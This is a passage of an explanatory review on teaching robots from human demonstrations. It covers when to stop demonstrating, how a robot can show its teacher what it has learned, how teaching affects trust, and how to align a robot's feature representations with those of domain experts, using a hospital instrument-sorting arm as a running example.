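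A well-chosen question can also show the person what the robot has learned. In one example, a robot learning to assemble a chair shows two movements that both grasp a leg but then carry it to different places. A viewer can infer that the robot has learned to grasp the leg but is uncertain where to put it. Some researchers choose questions partly to inform the teacher in this way. But if a robot asks only about difficult cases, its teacher sees an unrepresentative sample of its work and could easily underestimate its ability.

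Tian and colleagues fine-tuned robot policies with a small number of human preferences. One of their robots tended to pick up a bag of chips by squeezing the middle, while the user wanted it held by the edges. They used people's rankings to train the robot's vision network to pick out the details that mattered to the user, then built a reward function on that network. The reward function generated many artificial rankings, which they used to fine-tune the policy. They needed only 20 real rankings and report a fivefold reduction in human preference data. But if none of the 20 rankings reflected a particular preference, the artificial ones may repeatedly get it wrong.

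Fine-tuning a large pretrained model is another way to learn from few examples. The 2026 results given earlier ranged from 11% to 70% success, but the tasks differed too much to rank the methods. *Failing Forward* improved performance by adding corrected failures, which suggests that the content of the examples matters at least as much as their number.

Counting demonstrations also leaves out the pretraining data. If a demonstration lasts 30 seconds, 100 of them take 50 minutes. The 400 hours of home data used to train Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model are nearly 500 times as much, and that excludes the laboratory and web data. If the model learned to grip shiny objects by the middle from data the technician never sees, she has to test the robot to find out whether her 50 minutes of demonstrations corrected the habit. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* argues that the focus on massive pre-collected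 datasets, from which robots learn in isolation, is overshadowing research on robots that learn by interacting with people.

### When to stop teaching

However a robot learns, someone has to decide when it has seen enough examples. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the robot decide, because people often find it hard to tell whether a learned policy matches their intent. The robot doesn't know the demonstrator's reward function, so it can't score its policy directly. Instead, it keeps a probability distribution over the reward functions that might explain the demonstrations and checks how badly its policy could do under the plausible ones.

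They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$. The list $\phi(s)$ describes the situation (which tray the item is in, how full the tray is), and the weights $w$ express how much each feature matters. They assume that the demonstrator tends to choose good actions but sometimes slips:

$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{e^{\beta Q_R^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_R^*(s,b)}}$$

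Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, and $Q_R^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally under $R$. $\beta$ sets how reliable the demonstrator is, and at $\beta = 0$ she acts at random. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each reward function given the demonstrations, $P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$. In the experiments, every reward function starts out equally likely.

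In the scissors example, suppose the correct tray is worth 1, the wrong tray is worth 0, $\beta = 3$, and the only candidates are "use the left tray" and "use the emptier tray". Ten demonstrations in which the left tray is also the emptier one fit both candidates equally well and leave the odds at 50:50. Then the technician puts scissors into the left tray when it is the fuller one. This action has a probability of $e^3/(e^3+1) \approx 0.95$ under "left" and about 0.05 under "emptier", so the probability the arm assigns to "left" rises to 95%. A second demonstration of the same kind raises it to 99.8%.

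#### From uncertainty to a stopping rule

Next the robot needs a measure of how bad its policy would be if a particular reward function were the true one. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best possible policy under the same reward function. Since multiplying every reward by ten changes the raw regret without changing which behaviour is best, Trinh and colleagues normalize it:

$$\text{normalized regret} = \frac{V_R^* - V_R^{\pi}}{V_R^* - V_R^{\text{rand}}}$$

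The three values are the expected returns of the best policy, the robot's policy and a random policy. A result of 0 means the robot does as well as possible, and a result of 1 means it does no better than chance. Suppose the arm always uses the left tray, and in ordinary work each tray is the emptier one half the time. If the technician wants the left tray, the arm's regret is 0. If she wants the emptier tray, the arm is right half the time, as a random policy would be, and its regret is 1.

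The robot draws many reward functions from its distribution and calculates its regret under each. It then looks at a bad case instead of the average. The value-at-risk at level $\alpha$, written $\nu_\alpha$, is the $\alpha$-quantile of regret. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the robot gives a probability of only 5% to its regret being higher than $\nu_{0.95}$. It stops asking for demonstrations when

$$\nu_\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

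where $\varepsilon$ is the largest regret the user will accept.

A finite number of draws gives only an estimate of the quantile. With 100 draws sorted from smallest to largest, $Z_1, \dots, Z_{100}$, the obvious estimate is $Z_{95}$, but that value is above the true quantile only about 38% of the time. To be safer, the robot has to go further up the list. Each draw has a 95% chance of falling below the true quantile, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. The value $Z_j$ is above the quantile when at most $j-1$ draws fall below it:

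$$P(\nu_{0.95} < Z_j) = F(j-1;\,100,\,0.95) = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \binom{100}{i}\, 0.95^{\,i}\; 0.05^{\,100-i}$$

Since $F(97)$ is about 0.88 and $F(98)$ is about 0.96, the smallest value of $j - 1$ that gives 95% confidence is 98, so the bound is the 99th smallest of the 100 regrets. The calculation uses 95% both as a quantile and as a confidence level. The quantile reflects the robot's uncertainty about what the demonstrator wants, which only more demonstrations can reduce. The confidence level allows for luck in the draws, and drawing more reward functions brings the bound closer to the quantile.

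In the scissors example, ten uninformative demonstrations leave about half of the 100 regrets at 1, so the 99th is 1 and the arm asks for another demonstration. After one informative demonstration, about five regrets are still 1, so the 99th is almost certainly 1 too. After two, only about one draw in 400 has a regret of 1, so about 97% of the time the 99th is 0 and the arm stops.

#### How well the rule worked

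Trinh and colleagues tested the rule in four simulated environments: a grid of squares with different rewards, a driving task, a lunar lander, and a robot that must avoid a pit of lava. They compared it with two simpler rules. One stops when the policy stays the same over several demonstrations in a row. The other sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy reproduces all of them.

They scored each rule with the F1 score, which is 1 if a rule never stops too early or too late. In the grid and driving tasks, the regret rule scored close to 1.00 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. It also needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule, though its F1 scores were not significantly better. The rule that waits for a stable policy used slightly fewer demonstrations in those tasks but had much lower F1 scores. A policy can stop changing because the last few demonstrations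 were redundant, as the first ten with the scissors were. In the lander and lava tasks, the regret rule needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative.

The researchers also tested a version that stops once the policy beats an existing one by a chosen margin. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.95 to 1.00 in the grid and driving tasks and were 0.99 in the other two. The scores fell as the margin grew because the cautious bound made the robot continue when its policy was already good enough. Continuing too long is safer than stopping too early, which leaves the technician with a poorly trained arm that the system reports as ready, but the F1 score counts both errors equally. In a separate test with deliberately poor demonstrations, the rate of stopping too early stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were poor.

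Older bounds required too many demonstrations to be practical. To guarantee a normalized regret of 0.1 on a set of grids, a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng needed about 1.6 million demonstrations, and a 2007 method by Syed and Schapire needed about 3.7 million. Even for a regret of 0.5, they needed about 65,000 and 146,000, respectively. In a five-by-five grid, the Bayesian bound was close to zero after five or six demonstrations. Part of that gain comes from stronger assumptions. The new bound uses a model of how often the demonstrator makes mistakes, which the older methods did not, and it is only as reliable as that model. Each demonstration in the grid was also just one action in one state, much less than people usually mean by a demonstration.

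Letting the robot choose the state for each demonstration cut the number it needed by another 13%. At each step, it requested a demonstration at the state where its bound on regret was highest. The reduction was modest, and the researchers measured it only in the grid and driving tasks, but choosing states this way did not make the stopping decisions less accurate.

Eleven people then taught simulated robots in the grid and driving tasks without knowing which rule was in use. Afterwards they rated how well each final policy matched what they had intended, on a scale from 1 to 5.

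| Stopping rule | States demonstrated: grid | States demonstrated: driving | Mean rating: grid | Mean rating: driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret bound | 22% | 25% | 4.31 | 4.15 |
| Policy stays the same | 45% | 69% | 3.47 | 3.00 |
| Held-out demonstrations | 64% | 60% | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The regret rule needed significantly fewer demonstrations than the other two. It also needed over 60% fewer than in the simulations, even though 14% of people's demonstrations in the grid and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal. The researchers suspect that people chose more informative examples than the random ones in the simulations. People rated the regret rule's policies higher, but the differences were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that they preferred those policies. The ratings also reflect how satisfied people were with a policy they had just seen, not whether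 they could predict where it would fail.

#### What "enough" leaves out

A technician whose arm announces that it has had enough demonstrations could easily take this to mean that it can do the job. The sorting example shows why that would be a mistake. Suppose the arm places every item at once instead of turning plastic under the lamp first. With the Q-values given earlier and a batch that is 80% steel, this policy earns about 0.68 per item, the best policy earns 0.78, and choosing at random among the three options earns 0.42. Its normalized regret is

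$$\frac{0.782 - 0.680}{0.782 - 0.417} \approx 0.28$$

Trinh and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 in the user study. The arm is good enough by that threshold, although it fails on 60% of plastic parts. A stricter threshold would rule this arm out, but even an arm with zero regret would fail on 30% of plastic parts, because turning them raises its success rate only to 70%. The technician can't use regret to judge how often the arm succeeds, because regret only compares the arm with the best it could do.

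The method also assumes that the robot and the demonstrator use the same features. If the technician sorts partly by the colour of a tag and the arm's features include only shape and size, none of the reward functions it considers can depend on colour. If colour and shape go together in her demonstrations, the arm can become very confident in the wrong rule. Trinh and colleagues call this assumption strong but common, and cite work on the separate problem of aligning a robot's features with a person's.

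The arm must also be able to calculate how well a policy would do under each sampled reward function. If it wrongly expects plastic to behave like steel, all those calculations will contain the same error. The bound covers uncertainty about what the technician wants, but not about what happens when the gripper closes. The repeated sampling was slow even in these small environments, and a vision-language-action model would be much harder to assess this way.

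### Showing the teacher what the robot has learned

A robot can tell its teacher what it has learned, as well as when to stop. Habibian and colleagues distinguish implicit communication, in which the person watches the robot's behaviour change, from explicit communication, in which the robot extracts a signal from what it has learned and displays it. The signal might be the points it plans to move through, or the parts of a task where it is unsure. For example, someone teaching a car to drive on highways can concentrate on merging if she knows the car is unsure about it. Otherwise, she might demonstrate lane changes and overtaking at random.

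They tested both kinds with 12 people who taught a robot arm to fit legs to a chair. The arm had already partly learned the task, and participants could stop it at any time and move it to the right place. It added each correction to its data and retrained. To estimate its uncertainty, it trained several copies of its policy from different random starting points and compared the actions they proposed. If the actions differed by more than a set amount, it classified itself as uncertain.

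Each participant taught the robot arm under three conditions. In the first, the only feedback was the arm's movements. In the second, a computer monitor also showed the arm's planned points as coloured spheres, green where its uncertainty was low and red where it was high. In the third, an augmented-reality headset showed the points in the workspace, and an inflatable wristband tightened when the arm approached a point with high uncertainty.

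When people had only the arm's movements to judge by, they were wrong 35% of the time about which chair leg it was trying to fit, and then corrected it on a part of the task it wasn't attempting. They never made this mistake with either display. The arm also learned to place the legs more accurately with the displays, and most accurately with the headset and wristband.

This is good evidence that seeing a robot's plans improves teaching, though it comes from only 12 people and one task. Participants also trusted the arm significantly more with the monitor than with its movements alone. With the headset and wristband, average trust was higher than with movements alone, but not significantly, even though the arm made its smallest errors in that condition. With so few people, this could be chance, or trust may have depended partly on how comfortable the display was to use. The study didn't compare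 what each person expected of the arm with how well it then performed, so it can't show whether anyone's trust was accurate.

The wider research that Habibian and colleagues review has a similar gap. They list experiments in which confidence signals, screens and spoken explanations increased some measure of trust, and conclude that robots that reveal their learning will bring people's expectations closer to what the robots can do. Increased trust doesn't establish that, because someone who already trusted the robot too much would be worse off trusting it more. They acknowledge that the studies measured trust in different ways, from questionnaires to how often people intervened.

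### How teaching changes trust

People might also trust a robot differently simply because they taught it. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, tested this by randomly assigning people either to teach a virtual robot interactively or to supervise it. The robot was learning to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting, and the experimenters controlled its progress over 15 trials, from frequent mistakes to nearly flawless performance.

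The robot's early mistakes did less lasting damage to the teachers' trust than to the supervisors'. Teachers also came to trust the robot more on additional tasks and took more of the credit for its improvement. This was true even when the robot learned slowly.

The experimenters controlled how the robot improved, so a difference in its abilities is unlikely to explain why the two groups trusted it differently. Teaching itself seems to have raised trust. This counts against the idea that teaching helps only by giving people better evidence, although the teachers' trust could still have been more accurate. The robot ended up nearly flawless, so supervisors who lost faith early may have trusted it too little. Trusting it with the additional tasks is more worrying, because success at one task is weak evidence about another. It is also more worrying that the teachers credited themselves with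 progress the experimenters had arranged. A technician who believes she has fixed the arm's trouble with plastic has a reason to stop checking how it handles plastic, even if the trouble remains.

Tarakli (2026), in a doctoral thesis on teachable robots, reports a controlled study in which people who were more deeply involved in teaching felt more invested in the robot, but whether they saw it positively depended strongly on its transparency and behaviour. When a robot fails after a lesson, its teacher may blame the robot or herself. Hedlund, Johnson and Gombolay (2021), in *The Effects of a Robot's Performance on Human Teachers*, studied how the performance of robots that learn from demonstrations affects the people who teach them.

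Trust in turn affects how people teach. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, found that people switch between telling a robot what to do and evaluating what it did. Their choice depends on the robot's recent performance, its overall progress and their growing trust in it. Five good placements in a row could therefore change both how often the technician checks the arm and what she teaches it next. If all five parts were steel, she may move on to the next lesson before the arm has handled a plastic one.

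## Matching the robot's abstractions to those of domain experts

The rule for stopping demonstrations assumes that a robot and its teacher represent the task with the same features, but often they don't. The technician attends to only a few features of each instrument, and the arm simplifies its camera images before it acts. Each simplification is called an abstraction, or representation. If the arm's abstraction differs from the technician's, it can copy her without error for weeks even though it has learned a different task.

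Suppose she teaches the arm to separate sterile instruments from contaminated ones. She can't see bacteria, so she checks whether the wrapper is intact and whether a strip on it changed colour in the steriliser. By chance, the steriliser has run only long instruments that week, so in her 40 demonstrations every sterile item is long and every contaminated one is short. The arm learns to put long items in the clean tray. Its sorting matches hers until a pair of long forceps arrives in a torn wrapper, and it puts those in the clean tray too.

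Her trust was reasonable given the arm's record, but she could not have learned from that record which rule the arm followed. If she had known that the rule was based on shape, she could have predicted the mistake.

### A formal definition

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, define representation alignment as a search for the robot representation most similar to the human's. A person and a robot never receive quite the same input, so the definition starts from what each observes of the same sequence of states $\mathbf{s}$. The human observes $\mathbf{o}_H$ and keeps $\phi_H(\mathbf{o}_H)$. The robot observes $\mathbf{o}_R$ and keeps $\phi_R(\mathbf{o}_R)$. The best $\phi_R$ is the one that maximizes

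$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{\mathbf{s}} \left\| F^\top \phi_R(\mathbf{o}_R) - \phi_H(\mathbf{o}_H) \right\|_2^2 \;-\; \lambda \cdot \dim(\Phi_R)$$

Here $F$ is a linear map from the robot's representation to the human's, $\dim(\Phi_R)$ is the number of dimensions in the robot's representation, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per dimension.

Bobu and colleagues want an aligned representation to capture everything relevant to the task, leave out what is irrelevant, take little of the person's time and effort, and be easy to explain. The squared error addresses the first aim, since it is large when the person's features can't be recovered from the robot's. The size penalty discourages irrelevant features. Restricting $F$ to a linear translation limits the person's effort, because fitting a more complicated one would take many more labels. No term covers explanation, but Bobu and colleagues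 argue that it takes almost no extra work, because a robot that can translate its representation into the person's can show her examples labelled with the translation.

The sorting arm illustrates the formula. Items come in four kinds (long or short, sterile or contaminated), each counted once. Length is 1 for long and 0 for short, sterility is 1 for sterile and 0 for contaminated, and $\lambda = 0.1$.

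| What the arm represents | Squared error on the two kinds demonstrated | Squared error on all four kinds | $\psi$ over all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Sterility | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Shape and sterility | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

Shape predicts sterility perfectly for the two kinds of item the technician demonstrated. Over all four kinds, the best weight on shape is ½, which leaves an error of ¼ on each long item and 1 on the short sterile one. The definition gets this case right because it sums over every state, including those nobody has demonstrated. For the same reason, nobody can compute it for a real task, nor can anyone observe the technician's $\phi_H$ directly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no practical way to solve the equation. It is more useful as a standard for comparing methods.

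They apply that standard in a review of more than 100 papers. Raw camera images contain all the information the robot has, but learning to recognize sterility from them takes a lot of varied data. A short list of named features is easy to learn from and to read, as long as no important feature is missing. An embedding, a list of numbers computed inside a network, is compact but usually unreadable to the people who work with the robot. Graphs of objects and their relations are readable but laborious to build. The reviewers conclude that better structure improves alignment but always takes more human effort, so the practical question is what to ask people for.

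A robot may also fail to notice that it is missing a feature. In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng (2022) describe "feature confusion", in which a person's input refers to something the robot doesn't represent, but the robot can still explain the input using the features it has. When the technician moves the forceps out of the clean tray, an arm that knows only shape can treat this as a mistake, because its model of her allows for occasional mistakes and 40 demonstrations conflict with the move. Enough corrections would eventually rule out a mistake, but one probably won't.

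### Teaching one feature at a time

The most direct remedy is for the person to teach the missing feature separately from the task. People are poor at putting exact numbers on a feature, so *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) uses an easier kind of input called a feature trace. To teach a robot arm to keep a mug away from a laptop, the person places the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance feels safe.

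The robot assumes that the feature's value falls steadily along the trace, so each state should score higher than every later one. A trace of 31 states gives 465 ordered pairs, and ten such traces give 4,650. A network learns to reproduce these orderings with the same kind of model that robots use for preferences between two movements. It also learns that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. Once the robot has the feature, it only needs to learn how much weight to give it.

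Four traces were enough for an expert in the method to teach a real arm simple features, such as distance from a table or a laptop. A feature that discouraged passing between two objects needed more traces, and the network learned its general shape but missed the detail. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were less accurate than the expert's on average but far better than an untrained network, even though the participants had to drag the arm with a mouse.

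According to the 2024 review by Bobu and colleagues, rewards built on features taught this way had about a third as much error as rewards learned from raw observations. The advantage disappeared when the features were noisy.

The robot can also ask for a feature it lacks. When someone pushes the arm off its path, the robot calculates the most efficient push that would have produced the same change in the features it knows. If the person's push was very different from that, they were probably trying to change a feature the robot doesn't know, and the robot requests traces for that feature.

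In the user study, participants whose features were better than average on all three tasks were more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results. So people's confidence had some relation to what they had taught, which few studies of robot teaching check. But the comparison uses a subgroup of twelve people, and it doesn't show how accurate any one person's confidence was.

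Traces suit quantities that change as the arm moves, such as its distance from a laptop. The technician can't drag a pair of forceps gradually from contaminated to sterile, so she would have to teach the robot about sterility by labeling items or comparing them.

### Asking which behaviours are alike

Teaching features one by one also requires the person to know what they are, and people can't always break down what they care about into separate concepts (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023). In *SIRL*, the robot instead shows the person three movements and asks which two are most alike. Suppose the technician sees the robot put contaminated forceps in the used tray, contaminated scissors in the used tray, and sterile forceps in the clean tray. If she pairs the first two, she has told the robot that sterility matters more than shape, without naming either.

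The robot trains an embedding $\phi$ so that movements she finds alike end up close together. For an anchor $A$, a similar movement $P$ and a dissimilar one $N$, it minimizes

$$\max\big(d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\; 0\big)$$

where $d$ is the squared distance between two embeddings and $\alpha$ is a margin. If the embedding currently puts the two forceps 0.4 apart and the contaminated forceps and scissors 0.9 apart, a margin of 0.5 gives a loss of 1.0. Training lowers it by pulling the contaminated items together and pushing the sterile forceps away. Since neither of the two movements she chose is naturally the anchor, each takes a turn.

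Learning a representation this way takes many answers. On a simulated arm, where a movement consisted of 2,037 numbers, 100 answers gave no useful improvement, but larger sets of up to 1,000 produced better representations than the alternatives. One alternative, training the representation on ordinary preference queries, often did worse than a network with random weights. The researchers suspect that this training picked up features that merely correlated with the preferences in the training data, as shape does with sterility.

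Ten people then answered 100 questions each. A representation learned from their pooled answers predicted the two relevant features about twice as well as a random one. It worked about as well for a person whose answers the researchers had left out, which suggests that a department could share the work of teaching. But the gain was much smaller than in simulation, and some people struggled to judge similarity when both features changed at once. The main reason for wanting the method is to uncover features nobody has mentioned, and the study doesn't show that it can do this, because the researchers had told participants which two features mattered.

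Tian and colleagues, whose robot learned to hold a bag of chips by its edges, also define alignment through triples. Two representations agree if whichever of two videos is closer to a third in one is also closer in the other. However, they infer similarity from people's preference rankings of the videos, so the best video counts as closer to the second best than to the worst. The robot then scores its behaviour by how well it matches preferred videos in the resulting representation. In simulation, a representation learned on one robot body also transferred to another.

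Inferring similarity from preference keeps the number of rankings low but discards distinctions. The technician would give low rankings to both a contaminated tool in the clean tray and a sterile tool on the floor, but for different reasons, and training does little to distinguish them. This may not matter for fine-tuning one policy, but it would if she later wanted the arm to explain which of the two it was trying to avoid.

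### Letting a language model propose the abstraction

A language model can supply some of this knowledge without asking the person dozens of questions. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), the user describes the task in words, possibly incompletely, and the model selects what the robot should attend to. A follow-up, *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), breaks the method into steps. A captioning system first turns the scene into a list of text features, such as each object's type and colour. The language model uses this list and the task description to pick the relevant features. The system then rebuilds the scene with only those features, and the robot learns its policy from a few demonstrations in this reduced form.

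For "put the sterile instruments in the clean tray", the list might include length, colour, position, wrapper condition and strip colour. A good model would keep wrapper condition and strip colour but drop length, so the arm could no longer learn the shortcut from the 40 demonstrations. On simulated tasks, Peng and colleagues obtained abstractions similar to human-designed ones in much less time, and the resulting policies were less affected by misleading correlations.

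Those experiments used language models from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones would probably select better features, but two problems would remain. The language model can't select the strip if the caption doesn't include it. The hospital may also have conventions that appear in no training data, such as a yellow tag for instruments awaiting a second inspection. The technician can add that to the description if she thinks of it, but people tend to leave out what they take for granted. The list of selected features is short and in plain words, so she can at least check it before the arm moves.

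### Separating a preference from its context

Even when a robot has the right features, how much each one matters can depend on context. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a kitchen robot that can pass freely over a cold stove but should keep its distance from a hot one. The owner prefers safety over speed in both cases, but distance from the stove matters more for safety when the stove is hot. A robot that treats the hot and cold stove as separate tasks has to learn a new reward function for each stove setting.

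They call their solution a calibrated feature, a term unrelated to calibrated trust. It takes an ordinary feature $\phi_i$ and the whole state $s$ and returns an adjusted value, $\phi'_i(\phi_i(s), s)$. The reward is a weighted sum of these adjusted features, so the weights represent the stable preference and the adjustments account for the context.

Suppose the arm can carry a tool straight over the used tray or take a detour. Closeness to the used tray has a weight of −2 and travel time a weight of −1. The direct route scores 0.8 for closeness and 0.3 for time, and the detour scores 0.1 and 0.6. With a sterile tool, closeness counts in full, so the direct route totals −1.9 and the detour −0.8, and the arm takes the detour. With a contaminated tool, the adjusted closeness is zero on both routes, so the direct route totals −0.3 and the detour −0.6, and the arm takes the direct route even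 though the technician's weights haven't changed.

To learn the adjustment, the robot shows the expert two states and asks which one better respects a particular feature, or whether they are equal. For example, she might see the arm holding a contaminated tool directly over the used tray and then far from it, and answer that the two states are equal. Such answers teach the robot when a feature doesn't matter.

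In simulation, the method needed a tenth as many preference queries as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy, and with only 5 to 10 queries it was up to 15% more accurate. These counts exclude the initial 100 to 300 queries that both the method and the alternatives used to learn their representations. Twelve people then taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how heat should affect its distance from a stove. They rated features trained on as few as 25 of their answers as better than unadjusted ones, and features trained on 50 as better than those trained on 25. Ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 answers.

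In the simulations with continuous values, the robot sometimes failed to learn that stove distance is irrelevant when the stove is off, because too few of the randomly chosen questions covered that case. The method also needs someone or something to first supply base features that a person can understand. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest that language models could do this by writing features as code.

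### Giving an existing policy the expert's vocabulary

All these methods shape a representation before or while the robot learns. A hospital whose robot already has a working policy may instead want to connect that policy to its staff's vocabulary.

One way is to insert a concept bottleneck. Engineers rebuild part of the network so that it first predicts named concepts from the image ("wrapper intact", "strip changed", "transparent") and then chooses an action from those predictions alone. Technicians have to label images with the concepts and engineers have to retrain the policy, but a technician can then see which concept the network got wrong. If the arm puts forceps with a damaged wrapper in the clean tray and its display shows "wrapper intact: 0.9", she knows that it misread the wrapper. She can set the value to 0 and check whether the arm now chooses the other tray.

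The drawback is that the policy can't use anything the concepts leave out. If nobody listed "slippery", the arm loses whatever it had learned about slippery tools. Extra information can also leak through the concepts. The network may learn to output 0.91 for "wrapper intact" on long items and 0.93 on short ones, so that the score also encodes shape and the display no longer fully shows what the arm is using.

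The other way is to leave the policy unchanged and fit a symbolic description to its behaviour. *Bridging the Gap* (2020), by Sreedharan and colleagues, does this with terms that the user specifies, to answer contrastive questions such as "Why did you do this and not that?" Verma and Srivastava fit similar descriptions by asking the system what would happen if it tried a given sequence of actions, then inferring each action's conditions and effects from the answers.

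Elimination is a simple way to find an action's conditions. Suppose the technician asks why the arm didn't move a finished tray to the trolley straight away. Her vocabulary includes "tray full", "trolley empty" and "lid latched". A program simulates the move from many starting points and selects the successful runs. Some began with a half-empty tray and others with a tray already on the trolley, so neither "tray full" nor "trolley empty" can be a requirement. The lid was latched in every successful run. Since it isn't latched now, the program outputs the explanation that moving the tray requires a latched lid.

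The answer's reliability depends on the sampling. An irrelevant concept that holds in half of the successful trials has about a 3% chance of surviving five of them. If it holds in 95%, it has a 36% chance of surviving twenty, and the technician may get a false reason in her own words. If elimination removes every concept, she learns that her vocabulary lacks something the task depends on. Sreedharan and colleagues tested their explanations in user studies and note that the descriptions could also help users advise the robot or correct a faulty model. They list the effort of collecting concepts and the choice of a confidence threshold among the topics that need further discussion.

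Once the robot's concepts match the expert's, decision trees and formal specifications can express whole policies in the expert's terms. How much detail to include is a separate question.

### How coarse an abstraction should be

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, treat this as a problem of compression. Let $X$ be the detailed description of a situation, $Y$ what the person wants to predict, and $Z$ the abstraction she receives. The information bottleneck chooses $Z$ to maximize

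$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

Informativeness, $I(Y;Z)$, is the number of bits that $Z$ carries about $Y$. Complexity, $I(X;Z)$, is the number of bits of detail that $Z$ retains. $\beta$ sets how heavily complexity is penalized and is unrelated to the $\beta$ that describes a demonstrator's reliability. Sanneman and colleagues also measure distortion, the mean squared error of the best prediction of $Y$ from $Z$.

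Suppose the arm handles eight equally common kinds of instrument, six steel and two plastic. It places each steel kind correctly 95% of the time and each plastic kind 40% of the time. The technician wants to predict its success rate.

| Grouping | Complexity (bits) | Informativeness (bits) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one group | 0 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Long and short, with one plastic kind in each | 1.00 | 0 | 0.057 |
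| Steel and plastic | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Eight separate kinds | 3.00 | 0.81 | 0 |

Grouping by length makes her remember more without improving her predictions. Listing all eight kinds is nearly four times as complex as grouping them into steel and plastic, and she predicts no better with it. For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, grouping into steel and plastic is the best of the four options.

Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities match what people experience. They showed online participants heat maps of reward functions on a five-by-five grid, with the squares merged into one to eight regions. Some maps grouped squares by reward and others by an irrelevant property, such as horizontal position, so that complexity and distortion could vary separately. Participants ranked features by importance, drew the best path they could, and then rated their workload on a standard questionnaire.

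Among the 45 people whose data the researchers kept, both measures of understanding fell as distortion rose. The correlations were −0.83 and −0.97 for ranking on the two grids, and −0.68 and −0.63 for paths. Workload rose with complexity on the grid with random rewards (0.53), but the correlation on the smoother grid was weak and not significant (0.23). A combined analysis supported both relationships. In a second experiment with colours, distortion again predicted how well people ranked features, but not how well they chose paths. The researchers link this change to more complicated visualizations.

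The study's design probably accounts for part of the very high ranking correlations, because someone who sees two squares merged into one region can't know which is worth more. The path results are more informative, but they held in only one of the two domains. The theory gives designers a principled way to generate abstractions of different coarseness, but they still have to test whether people can use the resulting pictures.

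The right abstraction also depends on $Y$. Two groups, steel and plastic, are enough for a technician deciding what to check. An engineer who wants to know why plastic slips would need to split plastic further, because the two groups would have high distortion for her.

### Can one abstraction serve both learning and explanation?

Much of this research rests on the claim that a robot is both quicker to teach and easier to understand when it uses the same abstraction as the person teaching it. A robot that considers only a few relevant features has fewer possible rules to choose between, so it needs fewer examples. If the person uses the same features, she can understand the robot's reasons without having them put into other terms.

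The evidence for data-efficient learning is fairly good, though it comes mostly from simulations and small studies. Taught features cut error to a third, and calibrated features cut preference queries to a tenth. There is much less evidence for better explanation. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues write that their method supports appropriate trust calibration, but they asked participants to rate how well the robot had captured their preferences, not to predict what it would do. None of the studies described here measured both how many examples a robot needed and how well people could anticipate that robot's behaviour.

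However, the two may not always go together. The embedding from similarity queries helps a robot learn but consists of numbers that no technician could interpret. Control also needs detail that would clutter an explanation. The arm has to locate the edge of a clamp to within a few millimetres, while the technician needs to know only that the clamp is transparent. In information-bottleneck terms, the arm is predicting the best movement and the technician is predicting whether it will succeed, so the best compression for one needn't be the best for the other.

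A layered design partly addresses this. The robot can keep fine detail for movement and use a few shared concepts for larger decisions, such as which tray to use. The claim then holds only for the larger decisions. In the sorting example, it covers the contaminated forceps but not the clamp that slips because the gripper closed in the wrong place.

Using familiar words for the robot's concepts can create unwarranted trust. If the arm displays "sterile", the technician will assume it means what she means by the word. But the arm's concept may depend entirely on the colour strip and ignore tears, in which case the word raises her trust without giving her better evidence. Each concept needs to be tested separately, especially on items where it might differ from hers, such as a torn wrapper with a changed strip. A misleading label could be worse than an embedding she can't read, because she would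 at least know that she didn't understand the embedding.

### When the expert's own abstraction falls short

Alignment also assumes that there is an expert abstraction worth matching, but experts disagree. When Forsey-Smerek and colleagues grouped their participants' preferences about distance from a person, six of the twelve shared one general pattern and the other six held five variants of it. For distance from the stove, seven shared a pattern and the other five each had their own. The researchers propose that the robot should learn a general pattern and then adapt to each user, which is practical only if adapting takes few examples.

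That reply works for preferences but less well when experts disagree about a fact or a standard. If one technician counts an instrument with a torn outer wrapper and an intact inner one as sterile and another doesn't, an arm that adapts to whoever is on shift will be consistently wrong when it works with one of them. The hospital has to decide which standard is right, and the arm should follow the written protocol. Disagreement between teachers is mainly useful here for identifying which concepts need a ruling.

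Experts also can't always say what they attend to. Two methods are meant to help, but neither works reliably yet. A robot can ask about corrections it can't explain, but it has trouble telling a missing feature from a careless correction. Similarity queries are the other method, but the people who answered them had heard in advance what mattered.

A deeper objection is that the machine may have found a useful concept that no expert has. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing against itself without human supervision. They extracted concepts that appeared to go beyond existing chess knowledge and showed four top grandmasters example positions for each one. All four got better at solving such positions.

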